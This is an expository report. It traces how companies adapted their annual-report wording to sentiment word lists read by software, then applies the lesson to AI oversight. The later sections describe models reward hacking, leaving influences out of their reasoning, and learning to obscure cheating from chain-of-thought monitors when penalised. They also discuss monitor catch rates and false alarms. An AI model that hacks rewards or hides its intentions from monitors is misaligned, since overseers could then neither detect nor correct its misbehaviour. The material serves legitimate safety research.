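### How the list scores a report

Researchers used to count negative words with a list from the Harvard General Inquirer, a dictionary developed for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, tested the list on 50,115 annual reports from 1994 to 2008. They judged that 73.8% of the words counted as negative were usually neutral in finance. The list includes "tax", "cost" and "liability", as well as "vice", which generally appears in annual reports as part of "vice-president". Such words can also distort comparisons between industries.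 In one mining company's 1999 report, "mine" made up more than a quarter of the words counted as negative.

Loughran and McDonald considered how companies most likely used each word that occurred in at least 5% of the reports. Their own list has 2,337 negative words, including "felony", "misstatement" and "restated". About half of them are also on the Harvard list when that list is expanded to include all forms of each word.

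The simplest score is the share of a report's words that are on the list. The average was 1.39%, or about 280 words in a report of median length (20,000 words). Like LIWC, this method ignores context, so "felony" counts as negative even if a court overturned the conviction.

Loughran and McDonald also calculated a weighted score, in which each listed word contributes

(1 + log n)/(1 + log a) × log(N/D)

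Here n is the number of times the word occurs in the report, a adjusts for the report's length, N is the number of reports in the collection and D is the number that contain the word. More than 90% of the reports contain "loss", so its last factor is at most 0.1. For "aggravates", which occurs ten times in the collection, the last factor is above 8. A company can therefore lower its weighted score much more by removing one rare word than by removing one of its many uses of "loss".

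When Loughran and McDonald measured the simple share of a report's words that came from each list, companies with a higher share from the new list had significantly lower stock returns in the four days starting with the filing date. The Harvard share had no significant link to returns. When they weighted the words, the two lists did about equally well. Companies that faced shareholder lawsuits over alleged accounting fraud also had higher weighted scores on the new list, but not higher simple shares.

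Even so, the simple share of negative words correlated only very weakly with the four-day return (−0.021). If both followed normal curves, then in a random pair of reports, the one with the higher share would have the lower return about 50.7% of the time. Judged by returns, the measure was therefore only slightly better than chance before any later decline.

Loughran and McDonald chose a long list of negative words to make the words harder to avoid. They could have used the data to select a short list of the words most closely tied to low returns, but they reasoned that managers who knew of such a list would systematically avoid those words.

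### Fewer listed words at companies with many machine readers

In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested whether companies avoid the listed words because software reads their reports. They collected 359,819 annual and quarterly reports that 13,763 companies filed between 2003 and 2016. The SEC's logs record which internet address downloaded each report. The team counted an address as a machine if it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in one day or belonged to a known web crawler. To estimate how many machine readers a new report would have, they used downloads of the same company's reports over the previous four quarters.

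Machine downloads of companies' reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016. Five of the ten investors with the most machine downloads were hedge funds that trade on computer models. Some downloaded reports may not have been scored for tone, so the count is an upper limit on machine reading.

The team compared companies with many machine readers to companies with few, before and after 2011, for both word lists. If companies were reacting to the new list, a gap should open between the two groups after 2011 in their use of its words, but not in their use of the Harvard words. This is a natural experiment because companies had no control over when the journal published the list.

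The results largely fit that prediction. The table shows the additional change after 2011 for a company with about six times as many machine downloads (one standard deviation higher). Its figures are converted from the published coefficients into words per 20,000-word report.

| Words counted | Comparing companies within an industry | Comparing each company with itself over time |
|---|---|---|
| Loughran–McDonald negative words | −22 | −18 |
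| Harvard negative words | +4 | +10 |

An average report of that length in this sample had about 325 words from the Loughran–McDonald list, so the fall was 5% to 7%. Both falls were statistically significant, as was the rise of 10 Harvard words. Cao and colleagues suggest that managers replaced words on the new list with synonyms from the Harvard list. For example, a manager might have written "lower" instead of "declined". But most words that the Harvard list counts are neutral in finance, so companies may just have written more about costs and taxes.

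For the same reason, the Harvard list is an imperfect control. A better control would use words that sound equally bad to investors but that the software doesn't count, and few such words remain outside a list of 2,337. Without that control, the experiment can't fully separate writing for software from writing for people, since managers could also learn from the list which words human investors might dislike. The team did control for downloads by people, so human readers are less likely to explain the whole result.

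Across all companies, the words whose use fell most included "restatement", "misstatement", "declined", "late" and "alleged". Their frequency dropped by 10% to 35% between 2004–2010 and 2012–2016. Some of these words name events that may have become less common as companies recovered from the financial crisis. The main result still held when Cao and colleagues controlled for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives.

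Until about 2011, the use of listed words, relative to Harvard words, moved in parallel at companies with many machine readers and companies with few. It then fell further at companies with many. But 2011 is only an approximate date for the change. Loughran and McDonald's paper had been online since 2009, and other researchers had cited it only 10 times before 2011 but 243 times by 2013, so companies probably learned about the list gradually. Even before 2011, a company tended to use slightly fewer listed words when it had more machine readers. The study shows that a modest change took place within about five years of publication, but not how fast it happened.

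The version that Cao and colleagues published in 2023 adds a second test. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that accounts for word order and how words affect each other's meaning. Swapping a listed word for a synonym should change BERT's result less than it changes a count of listed words. The SEC's public download logs stopped in 2017, so the team used two other measures of machine readership. One was the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs. The other was the supply of people with information technology degrees in the states where the company's investors had their headquarters.

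The team used a version of BERT trained on financial text to label each sentence in the section where management discusses the year's results. After 2018, the share of negative sentences fell more at companies with more machine readers, by either measure. This suggests companies can change how whole sentences read, as well as single words.

The BERT result is weaker evidence than the 2011 result. The data exclude 2018 and end in 2019, so the period "after BERT" is a single year. The financial version of BERT dates from 2020, so no company could have tested its 2019 report on it, although companies may have been writing for language software in general. BERT is also far less capable than the language models investors can use now, so the test gives little indication of how well companies can write for those.

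### Whether the score became less informative

The score loses information when some companies remove many more listed words than others for reasons unrelated to their news. If every company removed 20 listed words, investors could lower their cutoff and use the score as before.

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart observed, in a discussion of British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. More recently, computer scientists have studied a version of the problem called strategic classification. They treat it as a game in which a designer chooses a classifier and people who know something about its rules change their inputs, which takes effort or money. The designer tries to allow for those changes in advance.

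Cao and colleagues built a model of this kind for company reports. Stripped of its trading details, it has a company choose how much to brighten its tone, a. Each unit of brightening raises the stock price by b, the company values a higher price at k per unit, and the risk of lawsuits and lost reputation costs ca². The company's gain is kba − ca², which is largest when

a = kb/(2c)

Companies brighten their tone more if they badly need a high stock price (a large k) and less if they fear lawsuits (a large c). These differences make the ranking unreliable, because a low score may mean either good news or a strong motive to hide bad news.

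Cao and colleagues estimated that, after 2011, the shift away from listed words was larger among companies about to raise money (a coefficient of −0.102, against −0.075 for the rest) and smaller in industries with a high risk of lawsuits (−0.054, against −0.090 in other industries). Both results go in the direction the model predicts, but neither is firm, because the team used one-sided tests and both would miss the usual 5% threshold with two-sided tests.

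The differences they measured are also too small to have ruined the score. A company with machine downloads one standard deviation higher cut its share of listed words by 0.15 to 0.18 of that share's own standard deviation. Suppose this adjustment is unrelated to the company's news, so that it acts as random noise with a standard deviation s of that size. The score's correlation with anything it used to predict is then multiplied by

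1/√(1 + s²)

For s = 0.18 this is 0.98, so the score would lose about 2% of its correlation. The real loss could be larger, because companies also differ in ways that machine downloads don't capture, and companies with the worst news may remove the most listed words. But the fall in listed words that Cao and colleagues found can't by itself explain a collapse in the score's usefulness.

Several studies suggest that the score became less useful or fails over longer periods. Cao and colleagues mention in a footnote that the listed words predicted stock returns less well after 2011. They add that this often happens to published predictors of returns, presumably because traders start to act on them. Prices may then adjust sooner, even if the words are as informative as before.

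*Disclosure Sentiment* (Frankel, Jennings and Lee, 2022) compared word lists with machine learning by how well each accounted for stock returns around annual reports and conference calls. Machine learning did significantly better. According to a summary in *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* (Zheng, Ng and colleagues, 2024), the word-list method failed to capture tone at all in annual reports filed between 1996 and 2019. Loughran and McDonald had found a faint link between word-list scores and returns in reports from 1994 to 2008. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the link weakened later, but it was so faint that a different choice of companies or control variables could also have removed it. Because the later result covers the whole period, it doesn't show when the score stopped working.

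Phan (2024) studied only the management discussion section of reports from 1994 to 2018. Traditional ways of scoring tone did not predict returns, but a new statistical method did, which is good evidence that the text still contained information. The study is poor evidence that the traditional methods had become less predictive, because Loughran and McDonald's simple score had no significant link to returns in that section even before they published the list.

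### Words that became less negative

Zheng and colleagues took a different approach and measured whether the listed words themselves still appeared in negative contexts. They used word2vec, a program that turns each word into a long row of numbers based on the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. The team trained a separate model for each year and each type of text, then gave every negative word an intensity score:

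intensity = cos(w, N) − cos(w, P)

Here w is the word's row of numbers, and N and P are the average rows for negative and positive words. The cosine, cos, measures similarity and is 1 when two rows point in the same direction. Suppose "impairment" has a similarity of 0.6 to the negative average and 0.1 to the positive one, so its intensity is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If companies start to surround it with reassuring words, the similarities might become 0.5 and 0.2, and the intensity would fall to 0.3, but a program that only counts words would detect no change.

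The team analysed 199,176 annual reports and 6.4 million news articles from 1997 to 2018, and managers' answers in 194,928 conference calls from 2003 to 2018. Listed negative words lost intensity in annual reports relative to both the calls and the news. Positive words showed no such difference.

The share of listed negative words in annual reports was 85% higher in 2018 than in 1997. This is compatible with the main finding of Cao and colleagues, who compared companies that had many machine readers with companies that had few. A company can use more listed words than it did ten years earlier and still use fewer than it would have without machine readers. Much of the rise came before anyone could have reacted to the list. In Loughran and McDonald's data, the average share rose from about 1.1% to 1.7% between 1994 and 2008.

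Zheng and colleagues suggest that managers blur bad news by putting positive words near negative ones. The share of sentences containing both kinds rose by 103%, but most of that increase may be automatic. If negative words become 85% more common and nothing else changes, chance alone should raise the share of sentences containing both kinds by nearly 85%, leaving only a small part of the rise for deliberate mixing to explain.

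### Legal advice and changes in business language

Legal pressure probably explains much of the increase in negative words. A company that warns investors about a risk is in a better position if they later sue. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also led companies to disclose more about weaknesses in their internal controls. Since late 2005, the SEC has required most companies to include a section on risk factors. Zheng and colleagues could extract that section from only about half as many reports as the section describing the business, so part of the rise may come from a section that older reports didn't have.

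Legal warnings can make a negative-word score less informative even when nobody is trying to fool software. If every company writes, out of caution, that litigation could adversely affect its results, "litigation" and "adversely" no longer distinguish troubled companies from others.

The comparison with calls and news helps rule out a general change in business language. If "loss" or "decline" had become milder words throughout the business world, they should have weakened in news articles too. The comparison does much less to rule out legal advice as an explanation, because journalists don't write risk warnings and managers rarely recite them when answering questions.

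Zheng and colleagues also compared intensity before and after the list's publication and found a significant fall in annual reports relative to the other texts. They found a similar fall when they split the years at 2002, the year of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A steady decline from 1997 to 2018 would produce both results, because the later years would have a lower average whichever year they chose for the split. These tests therefore don't establish that either event caused the change.

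The decline was also steeper for words that appear on both the Loughran–McDonald and Harvard lists. The team takes this as a sign that managers knew about both lists. But words on both lists tend to sound bad to any reader, so managers may have avoided them more without having heard of either list.

### The words that still carried information

Some listed words remained useful. Zheng and colleagues found that only the high-intensity negative words in management's discussion of the year's results were linked to later outcomes. When the share of these words was one standard deviation higher, stock returns were 0.16% lower, future earnings were lower by 5.27% of their standard deviation, and the odds of accounting fraud were 20.3% higher.

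The effect on returns is no smaller than in Loughran and McDonald's data, where a one-standard-deviation increase in listed words was associated with a return about 0.11 percentage points lower. This suggests that an updated list can do about as well as the original, though it doesn't mean that the words became more informative, because the samples differ.

The fraud result sounds stronger than it is. Under the normal-curve assumptions used earlier, d is roughly the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, so

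d = ln(1.203) = 0.18

and the AUC is 0.55. That is slightly worse than the typical single dictionary cue for lying. Fraud is also rare, so most companies with a high score would be honest.

An analyst could recalculate the intensity scores every year and drop words that have weakened. This would correct for both legal boilerplate and evasion, since it depends only on how companies now use the words. But it would not restore information that companies have removed from their reports, and companies that know the method could also change the context of the remaining words.

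### Prepared and spontaneous speech

The difference between reports and calls is consistent with the idea that preparation makes evasion easier. Managers, lawyers and communications staff can revise an annual report many times, and Cao and colleagues cite accounts of companies running drafts through software to see how they score. A manager answering an analyst has only a few seconds, and even one who had memorized the list would find it hard to avoid 2,337 words while explaining a bad quarter.

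Managers can still prepare for calls to some extent. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the hedge fund company Man Group, was coached to avoid words and phrases that trading software might pick up. In 43,462 recordings of calls from 2010 to 2016, Cao and colleagues found that managers sounded more positive, as scored by audio software, when their companies had more machine readers. An increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.28 standard deviations in how positive the voice sounded. This analysis didn't compare calls before and after an event such as the list's publication, so it is weaker evidence that software caused the difference. The recordings also included the prepared remarks that open most calls. Managers can rehearse answers to the questions analysts usually ask, so their answers to unexpected questions are probably the best test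 of how they talk without a script.

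## Keywords and sentiment in the reasoning of AI models before training against them

If training doesn't reward an AI model for passing a monitor, the model is unlikely to tailor its words to one, much like a manager answering an unexpected question. Studies of these models provide a baseline for measuring any later decline in the detectors' accuracy.

Researchers have searched models' reasoning for evidence of wrong answers and of misbehaviour, which leave different traces. A model can't report a mistake it hasn't detected, so a monitor looking for errors has to rely on indirect signs such as words of doubt. A model that cheats, however, may write its plan in its reasoning.

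### Words that predict wrong answers

In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) studied two models from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model correctly answered about 70% of 4,428 mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark and about 9% of 2,088 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions in many subjects.

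For each common word, the team compared the accuracy of answers whose reasoning contained it with the model's average accuracy. "Complexity", "guess", "stuck" and "hard" were most strongly linked to errors. When DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on Omni-MATH contained "guess", its answer was right about 30% of the time, compared with 72.5% overall. Claude's accuracy fell less, from 69% to about 55%. No word reliably predicted a correct answer.

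Some of the 25 words that most consistently predicted errors, such as "four", "positions" and "combination", have nothing to do with doubt. They probably point to problems about counting and arranging things, because discrete mathematics was the area of Omni-MATH where both models did worst. A monitor that relies on such words is partly detecting a hard topic and may fail on other topics.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also measured how often each model hedged, using a fixed list of expressions such as "might", "probably" and "it seems that". A hedge appeared in about 10% of sentences on Omni-MATH and 20% on HLE. The table gives the correlation r between the share of hedged sentences and a correct answer. If p is the share of correct answers, the size of r converts to an effect size by

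d = r/√(p(1 − p)(1 − r²))

| Model and benchmark | Correct answers | r | d | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | 72.5% | −0.24 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Omni-MATH | 69.1% | −0.14 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1, HLE | 8.6% | −0.10 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, HLE | 9.2% | −0.04 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

At its best, hedging separated wrong answers from right ones about as well as a CBCA total separates lies from truths. The correlations exaggerate the drop on HLE, because r shrinks when one outcome is rare. The effect size for DeepSeek-R1's hedging fell by about a third there. Claude's signal almost disappeared, and its correlation was not statistically significant.

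Combining words worked better. The next table uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between a detector's verdicts and the truth. It is 0 for a detector no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

| Predictor of a wrong answer | HLE | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network using the 25 words | 0.229 | 0.354 |
| Any of the five strongest words present | 0.215 | 0.305 |
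| The model's own stated confidence | 0.085 | 0.065 |

The team tested the networks on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so an MCC of 0.354 means a modest accuracy of at most 68%. Looking for five words was still far more informative than using the model's stated confidence. On HLE, both models' stated confidence was high for answers that were nearly always wrong.

These scores are probably somewhat too high. The team picked the 25 words because they were consistently linked to errors on both benchmarks, so neither benchmark was an independent test of the words. Kleinberg and colleagues objected to a similar practice in research on human lies.

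### Hard questions and doubtful answers

Words of doubt could predict errors only because hard questions produce both. A monitor could still use the words to pick out questions for a person to check, but they wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, separated the two explanations by having models answer each question 100 times and comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question. In two models derived from DeepSeek-R1, the wrong attempts contained more hedges per word and more expressions such as "wait", "however" and "alternatively". Question difficulty therefore can't explain the whole link between these words and errors.

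Wang and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on these expressions. Its F1 score was 0.75 for one model and 0.86 for the other. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of positive verdicts that were right. These scores may overstate how well the classifier works, because one that labelled every answer correct would also score 0.86 if 75% of a model's answers were correct. The paper reports neither the share of correct answers nor whether attempts at the same question appeared in both the training and the test data. If they did, the classifier could have learned to recognise easy questions.

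The pattern also appears outside mathematics and science. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) examined models classifying what people said in classrooms. Incorrect reasoning contained more tentative words, such as "might" and "could", and many more phrases such as "I think" and "I realize".

Words that sound like doubt are a poor guide to what a model is doing when it writes them. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point in each reasoning text after which the model's answer no longer changed. Across three models, sentences opened with "wait" or "but" about as often after that point as before it, whereas these words should have become rarer if they signalled real reconsideration. A person who read "wait, let me check" and reasonably assumed that the answer was still open would therefore often be wrong.

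Models also differ in vocabulary, so a word list that works on one can miss doubt in another. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) starts with general words for uncertainty and checking, then searches a model's own unlabelled reasoning for the expressions that model tends to use. Its score compares how much the model hedges with how much it verifies. This addresses the differences in vocabulary but requires a new list for each model.

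Models express much less doubt in their final answers than in their reasoning. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), they hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging separated the two with an AUC of 0.56, almost the same as a single dictionary cue for human lying. Models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers when a question left out information they needed and 22.3% when the question was complete, but the difference was not significant.

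### Changes in tone

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues measured sentiment by using another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to rate the most positive and most negative moments in each reasoning text from −1 to 1 and identify which came first. On Omni-MATH, accuracy was highest when the tone was steady or rose slightly, by about 0.1, and lower when it changed more in either direction. On HLE, tone was not linked to accuracy. Adding tone and hedging to the 25 words did not significantly improve predictions on the benchmark the network wasn't trained on.

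Reasoning length followed the same pattern. On Omni-MATH, accuracy was 6.2 percentage points lower for DeepSeek-R1 and 3 points lower for Claude with each additional 1,000 words, but on HLE, length did not predict accuracy.

Claude's reasoning tended to become more cheerful as it went on, while DeepSeek-R1's became slightly gloomier, although their accuracy was similar. A single cutoff for "worrying" tone would therefore flag one model more often than the other because of style. A typical sentiment monitor would also do worse on this test than o3-mini, which does more than count words. None of these studies tested whether tone predicts cheating.

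### Stated intentions to cheat

Reward hacking means passing an automatic check without doing the work the check is meant to measure, for instance by writing the expected output into a program. OpenAI found that models doing this often wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. It also found that a language-model monitor caught far more hacks when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions.

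A model's reasoning helps a monitor more when the cheating is hard to see in the model's actions. In a test on Terminal Wrench, a collection of coding runs in which an agent either solved a task honestly or hacked it, a monitor's AUC fell only from 0.97 to 0.92 when it lost access to the reasoning. *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) later used the same collection to explain why the drop was so small. In about 77% of the 1,095 hacks studied, the actions alone revealed the cheating. The other 23% were hacks that one monitor caught with the reasoning and another missed without it.

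About a third of the hacks in which the agent skipped part of the work depended on the reasoning in this way, compared with 9% of those in which it tampered with files or measurements. A missing step can look like an ordinary shortcut unless the agent explains why it left the step out.

A language-model monitor caught 96% of the reasoning-dependent hacks. When the researchers had another model rewrite the reasoning and left every action unchanged, the monitor caught 4% of them, while its catch rate on a random sample of all the detected hacks fell only from 98% to 73%. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026), in *Science News*, appears to report on this research. The reasoning was rewritten after the agents had acted. When agents hacked in live runs with no feedback from a monitor, the monitor's AUC was at least 0.97.

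The 96% was measured only on hacks that a monitor had already caught by reading the reasoning, so it excludes hacks that neither the actions nor the reasoning revealed.

Evidence from real incidents is subject to a similar selection effect, because incidents that leave little evidence are less likely to be noticed. This applies to *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, in which Rein (2026) judged that AI systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, since recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in reasoning and logs. In one case Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes.

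### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test how complete a model's reasoning is by asking it a question, then asking again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the change, and the model should mention the hint in its reasoning.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that when a hint influenced the model's answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 39% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25%. A monitor that relied on these acknowledgements would therefore have missed most cases of influence, even if it detected every one that was acknowledged.

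Models sometimes write "Let's hack" in their chain of thought, yet they often use a hinted answer without mentioning it. A likely explanation is that a model needs its chain of thought to work out a complicated exploit, but can adopt a ready-made answer without writing anything about it. *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) found a pattern that fits this explanation. Models frequently referred to hints given as an equation, which they had to solve, but often adopted a plain answer without mentioning it. They also tended to acknowledge a hint presented as the user's opinion but not one presented as leaked information, which makes cheating harder to detect from the chain of thought.

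The same argument suggests that easy cheating will be the hardest to detect by reading a model's reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* distinguishes hacks that a model states in its reasoning from hacks where the reasoning looks harmless. To detect the second kind, it proposes measuring how much reasoning the model needs to get the reward, regardless of the wording, because a loophole usually takes less effort than the real task.

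Models also omit influences on their answers when no artificial hint has been planted. Suppose a model is asked whether one river is longer than another, and separately whether the second is longer than the first. If it answers "yes" both times and gives a sensible-looking argument for each, something other than those arguments must be influencing its answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found inconsistencies of this kind on ordinary questions. Models trained to reason at length had fewer than other models, but still had some.

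Tests can also overstate how well monitors work, depending on how researchers induce the behaviour. If the prompt openly tells a model to favour some outcome, the instruction tends to reappear in the reasoning, where a monitor can find it. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared such instructions with implicit versions of the same influence. The implicit versions still changed the models' behaviour, but the monitor's detection rate was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of four settings and 11 points lower in a third.

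The acknowledgement rates from 2025 may already be out of date. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested frontier models for the UK AI Security Institute before release. They found that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than the team expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

### Keyword monitors against language-model monitors

No published study seems to have compared how well a keyword monitor and a language-model monitor detect an intention to cheat in the same reasoning. Taylor and colleagues note that developers now commonly use language models as monitors, so researchers may have had little interest in testing cruder keyword monitors.

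The most relevant evidence on cheating comes from Terminal Wrench, which includes a tool that deletes hacking vocabulary from an agent's reasoning and keeps the rest. Shiromani and Richter found that a language-model monitor still caught 56% of the reasoning-dependent hacks after the deletion, down from 97%, so the deleted words evidently held much of the evidence. A keyword monitor looking for those words would have caught none of the hacks after the deletion. Its accuracy on the original text would depend on how often honest agents use the same words. A programmer's "quick hack" is usually innocent, and a search for "skip the test" would also flag "I must not skip the test".

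*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared three methods on 10,276 cases in which a hint pointed to a wrong answer. The first searched for listed word patterns. The second, which *Lie to Me* (2026) also used, ran a pattern search and then had three language models vote on the cases it hadn't caught. The third had Claude Sonnet 4 judge every case. The methods disagreed, partly because they measured different things. A pattern search finds any mention of the hint, even one that rejects it, such as "The hint says B, but my calculation gives C." The Claude judge looked for signs that the answer depended on the hint.

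For that reason, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) used a language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These figures imply that about 16% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been right about 84% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 87% of the time, and 80% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, but the same arithmetic suggests that it missed about three quarters of the real acknowledgements.

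A language-model monitor's advantage over a keyword list depends on the model used and the question it has to answer.

### Rare misbehaviour and false alarms

As with the few liars among airport travellers, rare misbehaviour means mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 reasoning text in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 80% of bad texts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. Among 100,000 texts, 100 are bad and the monitor catches 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 good ones, which is 4,995. The share of flags that are correct is

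80/(80 + 4,995) = 0.016

or about 1.6%. A person reviewing the flags would read more than 60 texts for each bad one.

Shiromani and Richter set their main monitor's cutoff to flag about 5% of honest solutions, but it flagged 8.4%, so the 5% in the example is not a pessimistic assumption. For half of the flags in the example to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag at most 0.08% of good texts, or 1 in 1,250.

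Errors are much easier to detect reliably because they are common. DeepSeek-R1 got 27.5% of its Omni-MATH answers wrong. If a monitor caught 80% of those errors and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct answers, 86% of its flags would be right. The word lists for errors are far less accurate than this hypothetical monitor, but they can still help decide which answers to check.

An operator looking for rare misbehaviour can add a second monitor that checks only the texts the first one flags. If the second also caught 80% of bad texts and wrongly flagged 5% of good ones, and its errors were unrelated to the first monitor's, 64 bad texts and about 250 good ones would remain flagged. About 20% of the flags would then be correct, but the operator would miss 36 bad texts instead of 20. The gain would probably be smaller in practice because both monitors check the same words, so the second is likely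 to flag a harmless text that the first flagged.

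## Training a model with a monitor's verdict in its reward

The monitors described so far read reasoning from models that had not been trained to pass them. A developer who sees such a monitor working may want to discourage cheating by lowering the model's reward whenever the monitor flags its reasoning. But the model still earns reward for cheating that the monitor misses, usually more than it would for honest work.

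### The reward calculation

Suppose a model must write a program that passes some tests, and its reward is

reward = task reward − penalty if the monitor flags the reasoning

Cheating always passes the tests and earns 1. Honest work sometimes fails and earns 0.4 on average. The penalty is 0.7.

| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Cheating, not flagged | 1 |
| Honest work, not flagged | 0.4 |
| Cheating, flagged | 0.3 |

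Flagged cheating now loses to honest work, as the developer intended, but unflagged cheating still beats both.

The average reward depends on how often each kind of attempt gets flagged. If the monitor flags a share q of cheating and a share f of honest work, and the penalty is P, cheating averages 1 − Pq and honest work 0.4 − Pf. Honest work pays better only if

P(q − f) > 0.6

With a penalty of 0.7, honest work gets a higher average reward than cheating only if q − f, the share of cheating the monitor catches minus the share of honest work it wrongly flags, exceeds 0.86. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest work falls just short at 0.8, so cheating averages 0.37 and honest work 0.33. With a penalty of 1, cheating averages 0.1 and honest work 0.3.

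This calculation treats q as fixed, but training can change it. Undetected cheating scores higher than flagged cheating, so training makes undetected cheating more common and the monitor's catch rate falls. A penalty large enough to make honest work score higher than cheating at the start of training may be too small later.

A model that has to work out a complicated cheat in writing may also be less able to carry it out if its reasoning has to pass the monitor. If unflagged cheating succeeded half the time, it would earn an average reward of 0.5, still more than honest work, but at a 30% success rate it would earn 0.3, less than honest work.

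Learning to mislead a monitor can greatly reduce one model's accuracy on its task but have little effect on another's. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for solving simple equations while leading a monitor that read their reasoning to predict that they would fail. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to mislead the monitor almost every time, but its accuracy on the equations fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. A model from the same family with 7 billion parameters misled the monitor almost as completely without the same loss of accuracy.

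### Less cheating but even less detection

In March 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They took a language-model monitor that had caught coding hacks by reading the model's reasoning and added its verdict to the reward, penalising reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat. A separate check measured how often the model cheated. The model continued to cheat, but its reasoning changed and no longer triggered the monitor. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) summarise the lesson: a penalty can suppress visible evidence faster than it suppresses the behaviour.

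OpenAI did not release its training environment, so later teams built their own. Anwar and colleagues modelled theirs on OpenAI's. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, basic Python problems with two visible tests. The task reward depended only on those two tests. A third, hidden test checked whether the program solved the problem or merely produced the two expected answers. The monitor was another copy of Qwen2.5-7B that read the problem and the reasoning.

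The team set up two more tasks whose graders had known flaws. In one, the grader for hard mathematics problems accepted any negative number as correct. In the other, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the grader checked only whether the result compiled, not whether it preserved the statement's meaning. Training lasted 1,500 steps for coding, 2,000 for mathematics and 1,000 for Lean. The table gives averages over the last 100 steps.

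| Task | Rewarded for | Answers that cheated | Monitor's accuracy | Share of cheats caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task | 96% | 92% | 92–97% |
| Coding | Task and passing the monitor | 72% | 28% | 1–40% |
| Mathematics | Task | 99% | 32% | 31–32% |
| Mathematics | Task and passing the monitor | 97% | 6% | 3–7% |
| Lean | Task | 85% | 16% | 1–19% |
| Lean | Task and passing the monitor | 98% | 1% | 0–1% |

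Anwar and colleagues report accuracy, which counts both cheats caught and honest answers passed. The last column gives the lowest and highest catch rates compatible with each accuracy. In the second row, for instance, the monitor's accuracy was 28%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would also get 28%, because that is the share of answers that were not cheating.

On the coding task, the penalty reduced cheating. Out of every 100 answers, the number that cheated fell from 96 to 72, and the number that solved the problem rose from 3 to 25. These counts come from the hidden test, so they don't depend on the monitor. But the monitor became far less useful, as the number of cheats it missed rose from at most 8 to at least 43.

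Cheating on the coding task fell for about the first 400 steps and then rose again as the monitor stopped catching it, so a developer who ended the run at step 400 would have reported a success.

On the Lean task, however, the final model cheated more with the penalty than without it. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 gave much the same result. After training with the penalty, it cheated in 98% of its answers, and the monitor judged 2% correctly.

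The experiments used small models in environments designed to make cheating easy. Before the coding runs, the team trained the model on examples of cheating so that it would try to cheat, and for the mathematics runs, the team put hints about the flaw in the prompt. The monitor was no more capable than the model it judged. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a penalty can have this effect, but poor evidence of how often it would happen with a stronger monitor.

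### When only the output is judged

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, by Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), found that penalising bad outputs can make a model's reasoning less informative even when the developer keeps the monitor away from the chain of thought.

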